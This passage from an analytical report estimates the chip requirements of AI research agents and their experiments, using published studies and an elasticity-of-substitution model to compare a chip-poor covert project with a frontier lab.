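Most of the rest generates training data or serves customers. In the forecast, the agents' share stops at 6% because running more of them would leave the company with plenty of research labor but too few chips to test its ideas. AI 2027 calls this part of its work "a best guess not an informed forecast".

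The real gap between the two uses may be larger. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. If training took 40% of the chips, research would have taken about 13%, compared with 4% in the forecast.

### Adding experiments to the central fleet

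In the central case, the agents need 100 H100s to match 1,000 researchers and 500 to match 5,000. To add chips for experiments, some rows of the table multiply the agents' chips by a ratio from the records above, and others give each researcher-equivalent as many GPUs as one agent had. No row includes spare capacity.

| Basis | Experiment chips, 1,000 researchers | All chips, 1,000 researchers | All chips, 5,000 researchers | Agents' share |
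|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, early 2027 (2.3 per agent chip) | 230 | 330 | 1,700 | 30% |
| AI 2027, late 2027 (5.8 per agent chip) | 580 | 680 | 3,400 | 15% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by cost (10 per agent chip) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,500 | 9% |
| Safdar and Saadeldin (1.4 per researcher) | 1,400 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 7% |
| Zhou and colleagues (8 per researcher) | 8,000 | 8,100 | 40,500 | 1% |

The rows based on researchers make more sense in principle. If better software doubled the number of tokens each chip could generate, the agents would need only 50 H100s to run, but their experiments would take as long as before. But nobody has established that one of these agents does the work of exactly one researcher.

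Running the agents would take more chips than their experiments only if the agents needed a great deal of compute. In the unfavorable case, running 1,000 researchers takes 21,250 H100s, more than double the largest experiment allowance in the table.

### Small experiments and large models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations that went into training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used eight older Nvidia chips that together are slower than one H100.

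A laboratory that tests many ideas at once needs more than the eight chips used for one idea. If 1,000 researchers worked in groups of ten, with eight H100s per group, they would use 800. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed ideas and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up in large models. The hardware used to develop innovations was growing 2.1-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. He notes, though, that researchers with fewer chips would probably have found ways to use less.

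The case for large experiments rests on evidence that small ones reproduce little of the estimated gain from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced modern components one at a time in small models and found that these improvements together raised efficiency less than tenfold.

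Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM, the main design before the Transformer, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest runs, they attribute 88% of the reconstructed gain, on a log scale, to the switch to Transformers and to a better rule for dividing computation between parameters and data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation.

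These two studies are compatible. A small experiment was enough to show that the Transformer was better, but not how much better it would become. The rule for dividing computation is a more worrying example. An influential 2020 version recommended too little data, partly because it was fitted to small models, and correcting it took larger experiments. Chan and colleagues cite both the 2020 work and the paper that corrected it as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales.

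Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran into a similar problem. Its design did well on small image benchmarks but fell short of the best models on ImageNet-1K, a much larger one. Safdar and Saadeldin list carrying over decisions made at small scale among the difficulties of long projects. Scher relays reports from industry that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly.

Better planning can still save experiments, as it did in *AutoScientists*, where a team of agents needed about half as many as a single agent. When both started from a design the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments. Gao and colleagues tested this on a small language model, so the result supports replacing chips with labor only at that scale.

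### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace experiments across whole companies. They combine research compute, K, and labor, L, into one quantity:

**effective effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

γ is the weight given to compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a project can keep raising its effort by adding labor alone. If σ is below 1, its compute sets a ceiling on effort that no amount of labor can raise.

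Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of these near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labor cannot replace these experiments at all.

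Both estimates come from only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also applied the 1:3 ratio of research to training compute to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies substitute between those experiments and labor.

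Other researchers disagree about the implications. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion implausible if σ is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, however, gives about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how severe the bottleneck is.

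The dispute matters more to a covert project than to a laboratory because the project would have far fewer chips per unit of research labor.

### Why equal labor does not mean equal progress

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 5% of them ran experiments, the share given in AI 2027 for that year, OpenAI had 87,000 H100e for experiments. A project with 1,000 experiment chips would have roughly a hundredth as many.

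Suppose the project matched the laboratory's research labor. With equal weights on compute and labor (γ = ½) and a σ of 2.58, its effective effort under Whitfill and Wu's formula would be about 35% of the laboratory's. It could close that gap by tripling its labor, which would take another 200 H100s for agents in the central case. If σ is close to zero, its effective effort would be about 1% of the laboratory's, and adding agents would not help.

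The pessimistic figure assumes that the project's experiments use models as large as the laboratory's. The project could run just as many experiments on models a hundredth the size, but it would then have to extrapolate to identify the ideas that work at scale. More efficient algorithms would not necessarily help because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion. A project that had to test at frontier scale would therefore gain no additional near-frontier experiments.

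The staff count also understates the laboratory's labor because its researchers already use agents, so a project that matched only the number of people would still have less labor.

A lab without enough chips could not yet count on its agents to make up the difference by improving themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that progress would accelerate without extra chips or people only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though it seems to be rising.

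Better algorithms also don't produce a better model until somebody trains one. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a model's capabilities depend on training compute, data and algorithms. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train and Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million. A project with 1,100 H100s would need three and a half months to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than three years to train Llama 3.1 405B, with no chips left for agents or experiments during that time.
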